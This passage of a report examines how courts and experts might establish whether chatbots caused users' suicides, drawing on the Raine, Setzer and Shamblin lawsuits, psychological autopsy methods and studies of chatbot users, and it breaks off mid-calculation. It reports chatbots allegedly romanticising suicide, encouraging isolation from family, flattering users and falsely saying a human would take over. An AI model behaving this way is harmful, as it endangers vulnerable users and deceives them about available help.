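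Coders can reduce this error by comparing different replies to similar messages, but some will remain because the same words may reflect a passing mood in one message and a settled plan in another.

Evidence that the user acted on a reply is stronger. He might report having done what the chatbot suggested, repeat its phrasing, or adopt an idea that first appeared in its replies. After his first attempt in March, Adam wrote to ChatGPT about why it had failed and included the words "like you said". His family alleges that he had followed ChatGPT's instructions precisely. The phrase shows that he remembered an earlier reply and connected it with what he had done. It is weaker evidence about whether he would have lived without the chatbot's replies, because OpenAI could still argue that he would have made an attempt anyway, with information from somewhere else.

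### Sewell Setzer's last exchange

Sewell Setzer III, Megan Garcia's son, died in February 2024. (The court's order in *Garcia* misprints the year as 2025.) Moments before his death, he asked the chatbot character about coming home, and it affectionately pleaded with him to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that the suit also faulted the app for not referring him to a helpline.

The last reply came very shortly before Sewell's death, but the exchange is weak evidence on its own because he introduced the idea of coming home and may already have decided to die. To interpret the reply, a coder would need to check how earlier messages used "home". If he and the character had used it to mean being together after death, the reply looks like encouragement. If they had used it only for an imagined house, the reply looks more like a failure to recognise danger, and the family would have to show that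 a concerned question at that point would have stopped him.

The two sides also disagreed about who wrote parts of the log. After the suit became public, Character Technologies said that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies, which the app allowed, to make them sexually explicit. The case settled before any court examined that claim. The claim doesn't concern the last exchange, but it would affect any count of what the chatbot wrote.

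### Zane Shamblin's last hours

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died on July 25, 2025, after talking with ChatGPT from about 11:35 p.m. on July 24 until 4:11 a.m. His parents attached the transcript to The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), so a judge can read the quoted replies in context. According to Tech Justice Law, which also represents the parents, they are the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, committed manslaughter.

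Zane told ChatGPT that he had written a note and planned to die after finishing his drinks. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT then romanticised suicide for more than four hours. When he wrote that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, ChatGPT replied that this "ain't failure. it's just timing". At about two in the morning he asked why he was stalling, and ChatGPT assured him that he wasn't.

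These exchanges are better causal evidence than Sewell's because Zane gave a reason to live and later questioned his own delay, and both times the reply pushed him toward suicide. They resemble the moment the judge relied on in Michelle Carter's case. But Conrad Roy had broken off his attempt and went back within minutes of Carter's instruction, whereas Zane kept talking for about two more hours after he asked about stalling. Zane's parents argue that the long delay and his conditional wording show that he had not made up his mind. OpenAI could answer that he had made his preparations before the conversation began.

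The end of the log shows why coders need to know the whole history. From 3:54, Zane wrote much the same farewell eight times. ChatGPT answered the first two with affectionate goodbyes, the next five with a notice that a human would take over, and the last with another goodbye. No human was coming, according to the complaint, and Zane had reason to know it. Three weeks earlier he had received a similar notice and asked ChatGPT whether it could really connect him with someone. It said it could not and that the message appeared automatically. A coder who only counted the notices would record five attempts to get him help.

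The alleged isolation is harder to judge. The complaint claims that ChatGPT convinced Zane to cut himself off from his family, but several of the replies it quotes came after he had done so. When he felt guilty about leaving his phone on Do Not Disturb on his mother's birthday, ChatGPT told him he owed nobody his presence. After he didn't answer a call from his father, ChatGPT called this a "power move". Those replies are fairly good evidence that ChatGPT helped keep him away from his parents, but weaker evidence that it caused him to withdraw in the first place. On July 4, ChatGPT also offered to help him write a short message to let his family know he was alive.

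Unlike most logs, Zane's includes replies from before and after OpenAI released GPT-4o. In January 2024, before the release, he mentioned overthinking, and ChatGPT encouraged him to see a therapist. His parents contrast this with the replies he received in 2025. The contrast supports their claim that a design change altered the replies, but the problem he raised in 2024 was much milder. For a fair test, an engineer would have to give both versions of ChatGPT the same messages.

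The complaint also contains facts that OpenAI will use. Zane had considered suicide once in high school, a doctor prescribed him antidepressants in December 2024, and in June 2025 he wrote that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. He also wrote that he had been on AI apps from 11 in the morning until 3 at night, but these included products other than ChatGPT, so his OpenAI log covers an unknown share of those hours. OpenAI has responded to the litigation in general terms, asking people in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out "many factors and circumstances".

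### Why even a complete log can mislead

Most people who write to a chatbot about killing themselves do not do it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. About 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, or roughly 14,000 a week. Even if all of them had written such messages to ChatGPT in the week they died, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the users who write them in a week.

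The great majority of people who have suicidal thoughts survive them, so a family cannot treat every suicidal message as a sign that death was near and that any competent system would have prevented it. For the same reason, OpenAI cannot treat years of suicidal thoughts as proof that a user would have died anyway.

A log also leaves out whatever the user did not type. Adam's mother found him a few hours after the last messages the complaint quotes, and the chat does not show what he thought or did in between. He may have read a hotline number and considered calling it, or never noticed it. When a user describes a quarrel with his parents, the log records only the user's version. Silence after a reply is especially hard to interpret, because the user might have been upset, comforted or asleep.

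Hindsight also affects the coding. Anyone who knows that Sewell died will read his question about coming home as a farewell, but a coder who did not know might take it for part of a romantic story. Researchers could test for this by mixing extracts from users who died with extracts from users who lived, removing the endings, and asking coders to judge how dangerous each looks. If the coders cannot tell the two groups apart, the families will find it harder to argue that the danger was obvious from the words alone.

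### Studies of real chat logs

The largest study so far of chat logs from harmed users shows that coding the messages is useful but still uncertain. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. One of them died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to read by hand, so the researchers defined 28 codes and had a Gemini model label the messages with them.

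More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots often responded by acknowledging the user's feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time.

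Conversations tended to run much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. The researchers note that such messages could either promote heavy use or result from it, so this pattern alone would not prove a family's lawyer right in arguing that the romance kept the user talking.

To check the model's coding, they compared it with their own on 560 messages. The agreement, measured by a statistic called Cohen's kappa, was 0.566, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The formula is:

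kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each mark 20 per cent of replies as encouraging, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance alone (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A kappa of 0.566 would then mean that they agree on about 86 per cent and disagree on roughly 140 replies in a log of 1,000. The human coders did only slightly better among themselves, with a score of 0.613 on a related measure. This level of agreement is good enough to describe broad patterns in hundreds of thousands of messages, but not to settle what one decisive reply meant, so a lawyer would be right to insist that people read that reply themselves. The Gemini model also received only the three messages before each one it coded, so it would have missed any special meaning that Sewell and his character had given to "home" weeks earlier.

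The sampling limits the study more than the coding does. Many participants came from a support group or had already appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. That sample is reasonable for describing what happens in harmful cases, which was their aim. But without similar logs from people who came to no harm, the study can't show whether sycophancy is more common in harmful conversations than in ordinary ones.

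*Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations on Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, to see how often signs of suicide and self-injury risk arose and whether the app responded with crisis resources. An audit like this can supply the missing denominator because it does not begin with people who were harmed. But it is a poor comparison for Adam's or Zane's log because Ash has a separate safety system for these conversations and people use it for a narrower purpose than ChatGPT.

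A later study, *DelusionEval* (2026), took transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, cut them into 677 conversation histories, and had current models write the next reply. The models still showed behaviours associated with those spirals. This weakens a company's argument that a retired model was to blame, but it could also help a defendant argue that no safer design was available at the time. The result is evidence only about how a design produces replies.

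## What the person's history can show

To argue about specific causation, each side will hire a psychiatrist or psychologist to compare the conversation log with the rest of the user's life, including medical history, losses and what friends noticed. The usual method is the psychological autopsy, a structured reconstruction of a dead person's mental state from records and interviews. It can identify many of the problems in the person's life, but it can't easily show which of them caused the death.

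### How the psychological autopsy works

Edwin Shneidman, a psychologist in Los Angeles, developed the psychological autopsy to help the medical examiner decide whether an unexplained death was a suicide. In most chatbot cases nobody disputes that the death was a suicide, so the expert has to explain why the person died and why at that time.

The expert starts with records made before the death, such as medical notes, school reports and police files, then interviews people who knew the person. *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment* recommends interviewing at least two informants, whose accounts often contradict each other. A parent or partner usually knows most about the person's early life, according to *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut*.

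The next step is a diagnosis. In *Are school difficulties an early sign for mental disorder diagnosis*, interviewers put a standard set of psychiatric questions to someone who had known the dead person well. They checked the answers against hospital records and wrote a short case history, and a panel of experts then agreed on a diagnosis. An expert hired for a trial may have to make the diagnosis without a panel.

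Finally, the expert builds a timeline. *The Psychological Autopsy*, by Jacobs and Klein-Benheim, reproduces Shneidman's checklist, which covers recent stress, drinking, relationships, changes in routine and any family history of suicide. The checklist also covers successes and plans, which he called the "lifeside". In a lawsuit, a plan for the following week is some evidence that the person might have lived.

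The method works best when the person was well before the defendant did anything. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim describe a man of 39 who received a severe electric shock from a new drill and killed himself about five weeks later. Before the shock he was vigorous and had no psychiatric history. Afterwards he was forgetful, disoriented and depressed, so the expert could trace a continuous chain from the shock to the suicide. Few chatbot plaintiffs can describe such a clear change. A North Carolina couple are trying to, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Their suit alleges that Gemini drew their "once-healthy" 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession.

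### What the studies have found

Researchers also use the method to compare people who died by suicide with people who did not. *Risk factors for suicide in adults* (Favril, Yu and colleagues, 2022) combines 37 such studies from 23 countries, covering 5,633 suicides and 7,101 comparison subjects. It reports odds ratios, which divide the odds of having a risk factor among the people who died by the odds among the others, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

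| Risk factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any mental disorder | 13.1 | 9.9 to 17.4 |
| Adverse life event in the past month | 10.4 | 7.1 to 15.3 |
| History of self-harm | 10.1 | 6.6 to 15.6 |
| Relationship conflict | 5.0 | 3.3 to 7.6 |
| Social isolation | 4.0 | 2.1 to 7.7 |
| Bereavement | 1.2 | 0.5 to 3.1 |

About 71 per cent of the people who died had a mental disorder, compared with 22 per cent of the others. Company lawyers will quote these figures, but the risk factors overlap. When studies adjusted for other factors, the estimates fell by about a fifth on average, and the estimate for self-harm fell by half. Favril and colleagues also warn against applying their results to adolescents, which would rule out using them in the cases of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. All 37 studies predate ChatGPT, so none of them gives an odds ratio for talking to a chatbot.

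### Grief, hindsight and judgement

Everyone the expert interviews already knows the outcome. *Life Events and Coping Strategies Among Young People Who Died by Suicide* notes that this knowledge inevitably affects their answers, and that relatives may "search after meaning" and find causes that explain the death. *The epistemology of death* (Kaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) also points out that people remember earlier months less accurately than the last days. This is a particular problem in a chatbot case because the jury needs to know what the user was like before he started using the app.

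The expert reviewing the person's history also knows the outcome. According to Kaya and colleagues, a person's mood sometimes improves before a suicide because he has decided to die. An expert can therefore treat both low and high spirits as warning signs, and a theory that fits either is hard to disprove.

A lawsuit adds to these problems because the main informants are often the plaintiffs. A mother who believes that ChatGPT killed her son may sincerely remember him as happier than his teachers do. The log helps because the user wrote it at the time, without knowing what would happen. But Kaya and colleagues find that the method has no universally accepted protocol, so two competent experts can weigh the same log and interviews differently. To address this, Snider, Hane and Berman's *Standardizing the Psychological Autopsy* proposed a standard template for legal cases.

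### How courts have received it

In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a Florida appeals court upheld a mother's conviction for abusing her teenage daughter, who had killed herself after the mother made her work as a nude dancer. A psychiatrist had testified based on a psychological autopsy, a method the mother argued was unreliable. The judges saw no difference between his opinion and a psychiatrist's opinion on whether a defendant was sane at the time of a crime. The comparison is generous, because a psychiatrist assessing sanity can usually interview the defendant.

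The expert in that case did not have to show that the abuse was the only cause. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim, whose article draws on that reconstruction, conclude that without the abuse the girl would not have killed herself "at the particular time she did". A family suing OpenAI would want its expert to reach almost the same conclusion about the chatbot.

Federal judges have been more willing to accept the psychological autopsy method than an expert's experience alone. According to the Expert Institute, a court in Washington, D.C., rejected a psychiatrist's opinion about a suicide partly because he did not claim to have performed a psychological autopsy. Expert Institute's *Psychological Autopsy Method Fails To Meet Daubert Reliability Requirements* reports that a New Mexico court excluded an expert who had used the method on a death that was not a suicide, but the court called it the "most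 scientifically rigorous" way to find what contributed to a suicide.

The closest ruling to a chatbot case came from Georgia in August 2024. A mother blamed a school for failing to respond when other pupils bullied her child, who later died by suicide. Law360 (2024) reported that the magistrate judge let her psychologist testify about the factors that contributed to the death. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Psychology Expert Witness’ Testimony Assessing Causal Factors Leading up to a Suicide* (2024), the expert described a causal chain of stressors and considered the child's attention-deficit disorder. Like many chatbot plaintiffs, the mother blamed other people's words and an institution's failure to act for the death of a child who had other difficulties.

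A good account of one person's life cannot make up for weak evidence of general causation. *Daubert and Suicide Risk of Antidepressants in Children* (2005) recounts *Miller v. Pfizer* (2004), a case about a 13-year-old boy and the antidepressant Zoloft. Court-appointed specialists could not reproduce the family's expert's estimate of the drug's risk. The trial court excluded the expert and granted summary judgment for Pfizer, and an appeals court upheld both decisions.

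As of early December 2026, neither side in a chatbot suit is known to have released an expert report on specific causation, and no professional body is known to have published a method for writing one. The advice so far is mostly about treatment. Psychiatric Times (2025), for example, suggested that psychiatrists read chatbot transcripts with their patients, and *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026) is about people who use chatbots for therapy.

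### Ruling out other causes

In drug and chemical cases, doctors usually argue specific causation by differential etiology, in which they list every plausible cause of an illness and eliminate as many as they can. Suppose a man's liver fails and the plausible causes are a virus, alcohol and a new drug. If blood tests exclude the virus and he does not drink, the drug is the probable cause.

This reasoning works when evidence for one cause is evidence against the others. The causes of a suicide usually combine, so proof that a user was depressed does not rule out the chatbot as a cause.

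The psychologists Franklin and Ribeiro describe suicide using the philosopher J. L. Mackie's terms. On this view, many conditions together are enough to produce the death, though none is enough by itself. Other combinations could also have led to suicide, but each condition is a necessary part of the one that occurred. If a chatbot's reply was one of those conditions, it passes the but-for test, however small its contribution, unless another sufficient combination was already in place at the time.

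Experts can easily forget that a person's vulnerability and an outside event can both be causes of a suicide. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim describe a 55-year-old bank executive who killed himself when his bank got into trouble. They found no mental illness and concluded that the proximate cause was a vulnerable personality that could not bear failure. The judge rejected the claim for workers' compensation, which in Massachusetts required proof of an unsound mind. But the bank's trouble could also have been a cause. The man had presumably had the same personality for decades, and without the trouble he might well not have killed himself that day. An AI company's expert could make the same mistake by naming a user's depression as the only cause.

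A better procedure is to apply the but-for test to each factor in turn, but nobody is good at doing this for a suicide, even with a full list of the factors.

### Why a bad history does not mean a certain death

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years that had followed people over time. The studies gave 3,428 estimates of how well a risk factor predicted later suicidal thoughts or behaviors. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that period. Franklin and Ribeiro explain that a random guess would be right about 50 per cent of the time, and that no known risk factor does much better than 60 per cent.

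A risk factor can have a large odds ratio and still be a poor predictor of who will die by suicide. *Serious suicide attempts and risk of suicide death* examined 2,674 suicides among patients of eight American healthcare systems and found that an earlier attempt needing medical attention raised the risk about 39 times. But only 11.3 per cent of the people who died had made such an attempt. Suppose a psychiatrist is shown pairs of people, one who died by suicide and one who lived, and knows only whether each had made such an attempt. In most pairs neither had, so she would have to guess, and on those figures she would identify the person who died about 55 per cent of the time. The absolute risk also stays low. If one person in 10,000 normally dies by suicide in a year, a risk 39 times higher is about 0.4 per cent a year.

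Predictions over shorter periods are not much more accurate. *Short-Term Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, from the Military Suicide Research Consortium, describes a study that followed more than 1,000 suicidal or self-injuring adults for 28 days. Close to 10 per cent attempted suicide, but warning signs such as insomnia and hopelessness barely helped to identify who would.

One objection, made in *Suicide risk assessment*, is that no clinician relies on a single factor. Franklin and Ribeiro themselves hoped that software combining hundreds of factors would do far better. But a later analysis of 53 machine-learning studies found the models' accuracy too low for screening, according to *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025).

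OpenAI cannot show that a user would have died anyway just by listing his risk factors. Recent suicide attempts are much stronger evidence than suicidal thoughts from years earlier. In the healthcare study, most of the recorded attempts fell within 20 weeks of the death, so Adam Raine's four alleged attempts in three weeks help the company's case more than his suicidal thoughts at age 11 do.

The same research also weakens the families' case. If experts who know dozens of facts about a person cannot tell whether he will die, they will find it hard to say that the chatbot changed the outcome, and that uncertainty favours the company because the family has the burden of proof. Franklin and Ribeiro go further and argue that factors which predict suicide so poorly must be weak causes at best. That may be true on average, but a factor that is harmless to nearly everyone can still be decisive for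 one man. Investigators often explain a plane crash that nobody could have predicted, but they have wreckage to examine, and a family needs comparable evidence from the user's last days.

### How long a crisis lasts

Whether ending the conversation or alerting someone would have saved a user depends partly on how long his crisis would have lasted. There is good evidence that many suicidal crises are short. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* examined 2,274 patients whom a Japanese hospital treated after suicide attempts. For 59.7 per cent, the suicidal thoughts had begun that same day, and for another 21.6 per cent within the week. The researchers left out 544 patients because they could not tell when the thoughts had begun, and some of those patients may have had suicidal thoughts for years.

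Someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts may still attempt suicide after only a short crisis. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* reports that first thoughts of suicide often come years before an attempt, while the step from thinking to acting often takes only days or hours. In interviews for *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 survivors described the decision as sudden, and several said they still felt ambivalent when they made it. Survivors usually come to regret the attempt, as *Exploration-Exploitation and Suicidal Behavior in Borderline Personality Disorder and Depression* notes. But survivors may have been less determined than people who died, so this evidence probably makes interrupting a crisis look somewhat more effective than it is.

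Whether someone survives a crisis also depends on whether a lethal means is within reach. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* calls access to means arguably the most important factor in the step to action, and restricting it one of the most effective forms of prevention. Companies will use this to point to what was in the user's home. Psychiatric Times judged that what was available to Sewell Setzer mattered more than his dialogue with the chatbot. The law allows both to be factual causes, though that judgment may be sound guidance for parents. The research also helps families who allege that a chatbot supplied practical information, because knowledge of means, like access to them, appears to raise the risk.

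A locked cabinet makes self-harm harder for as long as the crisis lasts, but ending a chat leaves the means as accessible as before. The family's case is therefore stronger if the safer design would also have brought someone to the user in person.

Some chatbot harm may develop too slowly for a last-minute interruption to matter. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A family that accepts this account has to show what an earlier design change would have done, which requires the jury to consider how several weeks, rather than one night, would have gone differently.

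### One user and two experts

Daniel, an invented user, was 24. He had suicidal thoughts at 17 but had never attempted suicide. In March he began talking to a chatbot, and by May he was spending four hours a day on it. His father died on May 20. Daniel killed himself three weeks later, after a late-night conversation in which the chatbot agreed that his family would cope without him.

The family's expert would say that Daniel had gone seven years without acting on those early thoughts. He had booked a holiday for August. His sleep and friendships deteriorated in April, after he started using the chatbot but before his father died. She would add that bereavement has an odds ratio of only 1.2 in the review by Favril and colleagues, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. In her opinion, the chatbot isolated Daniel, and its last replies took away a reason to live.

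The company's expert would quote the same review, which gives an odds ratio of 10.4 for an adverse event in the past month, and point out that Daniel's father fell ill in February. He would argue that Daniel turned to the chatbot because he was already in distress, and that the same distress ruined his sleep. He would also argue that the thoughts at 17 show how Daniel reacted to pressure, and that Daniel would have reacted the same way without the app.

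Both accounts fit the records, and another interview with Daniel's mother is unlikely to settle the matter. But suppose his brother had invited him to stay that night, and Daniel had accepted but later cancelled by text. The time of that text would help more than anything else in the file to decide between the experts' accounts. If he cancelled at eight o'clock, before he opened the app, he had probably already decided to be alone, and the company's account is stronger. If he cancelled at 10.52, two minutes after the chatbot told him he would only be in the way, the reply probably changed what he did and kept him from someone who might have stopped him.

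Even then, the family would have to prove that a better-designed chatbot would not have written that reply. The company could also argue that Daniel might have died at his brother's home, or a few days later. But many crises are short, so a jury could reasonably find that he would probably have survived the night. The company would find it much harder to predict a death a few days later.

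## What studies of users show

An expert who blames a chatbot for one user's death assumes general causation, meaning that chatbots can lead people to suicide at all. As of early December 2026, no study is known to have compared suicides or suicide attempts among chatbot users with those among similar non-users. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review for the helpline Crisis Text Line, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no study that had followed young users over time to see whether chatbots changed their risk. Most researchers have measured loneliness, mood or dependence instead, and the effects they report are small, some beneficial and some harmful.

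### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which version of a product, so the groups should not differ in other ways. The best-known trial of ChatGPT is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use, but not suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

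Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Since everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. People assigned to personal conversations ended up a little lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot.

A family's lawyer will probably prefer another result, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. But the participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but someone whose life got worse in the second week might have talked more because of it. Participants also used ChatGPT far less than the people described in the lawsuits. They averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged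 less than 28.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing two features that the California petitioners blame, relationship-seeking behaviour and memory of earlier conversations. They altered the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion or claiming life experiences. Then 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions made no measurable difference to a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made no difference to that score either.

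Participants who discussed emotional topics finished the month slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than another group that had talked with the AI only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

The trial does give the families some evidence on dependence. Over time, 23 per cent of participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed this pattern. That supports the first step of a theory that design leads to dependence and dependence leads to suicide. The second step remains untested, because this trial did not measure suicidality either.

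A trial of this size also could not have detected an effect on deaths. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, we would expect about 0.014 suicides among 2,028 people in four weeks, so researchers would need to run about 70 such trials to expect one. Even if a chatbot multiplied the risk by ten, the trial would probably have recorded no suicides. A company therefore cannot use the result as evidence that its product is safe for suicidal users.

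Companies can also point to trials in which chatbots helped. *The Digital Mirror* describes a month-long trial by Heinz and colleagues of a chatbot built for therapy. Among 210 people with mental health problems, symptoms improved more in those who used the chatbot than in those on a waiting list. The evidence is still limited, however. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) searched nine databases and included only ten studies, which measured anxiety and depression, not suicide.

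Companion apps seem to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who chatted with a companion every day for a week were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, so it left out anyone who quit because the chats were upsetting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one study in which a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger, and another in which daily texting with an AI helped less than texting with a randomly assigned person.

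These trials are good evidence that talking to a chatbot is not harmful in general, but poor evidence about what happens when a suicidal user talks to a general-purpose chatbot for hours, since trials usually exclude people in immediate danger. A chatbot can also benefit users on average while harming a few of them.

### Surveys and cohorts

The figure lawyers are most likely to misuse comes from a survey of 1,805 American adults under 50. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had thought about killing themselves in the past year had 2.42 times the odds of using AI heavily for their mental health (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95). The outcome was heavy use of AI, not suicide, so this is not the doubled risk some courts want. The survey also asked about suicidal thoughts and AI use at the same time, so it cannot show which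 came first, and people with suicidal thoughts have an obvious reason to look for something to talk to.

Surveys of mood have the same weakness. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* and found that daily users of AI had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. They write that depression leading people to use AI more would explain the results equally well. They found no significant link among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group of Zane Shamblin and the invented Daniel. Their questionnaire included a question about thoughts of death and self-harm, but they did not report the answers separately.

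*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, shows how easily a link between AI use and depressive symptoms can mislead. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more depressive symptoms (a standardised coefficient of 0.039), but those who used it for programming had more still (0.057). Programming with an AI is unlikely to make students depressed, so both numbers probably partly reflect which students choose which use.

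Adjusting for background differences can remove most of an apparent effect. In *Associations in Both Directions Between Internet Gaming Disorder and Suicidal Ideation*, a study of about 58,000 Chinese adolescents who play video games, those with a gaming disorder had 5.38 times the odds of having attempted suicide as those without one. After the fullest adjustment, they had 1.48 times the odds. A chatbot study that adjusted only for age and sex could exaggerate the effect of chatbot use just as much.

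*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use later, which went with slightly lower well-being, an indirect link of −0.02 to −0.03 in standardised units. Use at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being. Because later use and later well-being were both measured in the second survey, the study does not show whether the heavier use came before or after the lower well-being. The researchers did not measure suicidality, and the 743 people who did not answer the second survey may include those who fared worst.

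*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to measuring suicidality. It used Reddit posts to compare 1,984 users of the companion app Replika with matched Reddit users who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. The comparison covered each person's posts in the year before and the year after the first post on a Replika forum. Software trained on a suicide-support forum estimated how many posts contained suicidal language. Such language increased among the Replika users by 28 to 52 per cent relative to the three comparison groups.

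This design is more careful than a survey because it compares people with their own past, which removes differences between them that stay fixed. It cannot remove the effect of a new event, such as a divorce, that leads someone both to Replika and to despair. The period also includes February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play and many users mourned the companions they felt they had lost. Writing about suicide is also different from attempting it, and someone who starts to admit suicidal thoughts may even be safer than before. If a lawyer nonetheless treated the highest figure as a relative risk of 1.52 for suicide, the probability-of-causation formula would give only 34 per cent.

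Users' own accounts support both sides. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This is alarming evidence of what the adolescents remembered chatbots saying, but it doesn't show what they did next. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* reports that 92.7 per cent of the young Americans who had asked AI for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) notes that some Replika users have reported fewer suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve some weight, but people would also give good ratings to a chatbot that flattered them while harming them.

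A smaller finding concerns the hotline referrals the companies rely on. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

### Case reports

Doctors have begun to publish accounts of patients whose delusions grew alongside their use of a chatbot. The order of events is often the most informative detail in these accounts. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with an AI only after his psychosis had started and doctors had prescribed medication. The AI cannot have caused the onset, though it may have helped to keep the illness going.

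In Aquilina (2026), *Digital Echo Chambers*, the order of events fits a causal role for the chatbot better. A 13-year-old girl exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She then arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur. But she also had a fever and cold symptoms and had not slept for a week, and her doctors investigated physical causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a third case, in which the doctors thought the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. A California jury could still find such a factor substantial.

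*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* reports an audit of 28 patients in Nigeria. Three of them said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot exchange in which they felt rejected or dismissed. The lawsuits mostly allege the opposite problem, that the chatbot agreed too readily. If both harms are real, making a chatbot colder could protect some users and hurt others, which complicates any claim about a safer design.

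*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that case reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does. A handful of reports can be convincing when an injury is otherwise extremely rare, like the limb defects that thalidomide caused in the early 1960s, but suicide is much too common for so few reports to be convincing.

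### What OpenAI knows about suicidal users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that the first figure meant about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI warned that it has to accept some false alarms from its software to catch enough real cases, and that later measurements might not be comparable. It described further self-harm safeguards in May 2026 but is not known to have published a newer estimate.

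The figure is strong evidence that many users need help, and that OpenAI knew this by October 2025. After publishing it, the company cannot plausibly call suicidal users unforeseeable. But Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin died before it was published, so their families will want internal documents showing when OpenAI first had similar estimates.

The figure of 1.2 million is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because there is no comparison group. Nobody knows how many of those people would have been suicidal that week without ChatGPT. Suicidal thoughts are common anyway: 18.2 per cent of Ueda's sample reported them in the past year. The number would be high if ChatGPT made people suicidal, but also if suicidal people used it because it comforted them. A future rise could mean more despair, more trust in the product or better detection.

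### The deaths to expect if ChatGPT had no effect

Suppose that ChatGPT has 800 million users and that they die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average. The expected number of deaths, if the product had no effect on anyone, is:

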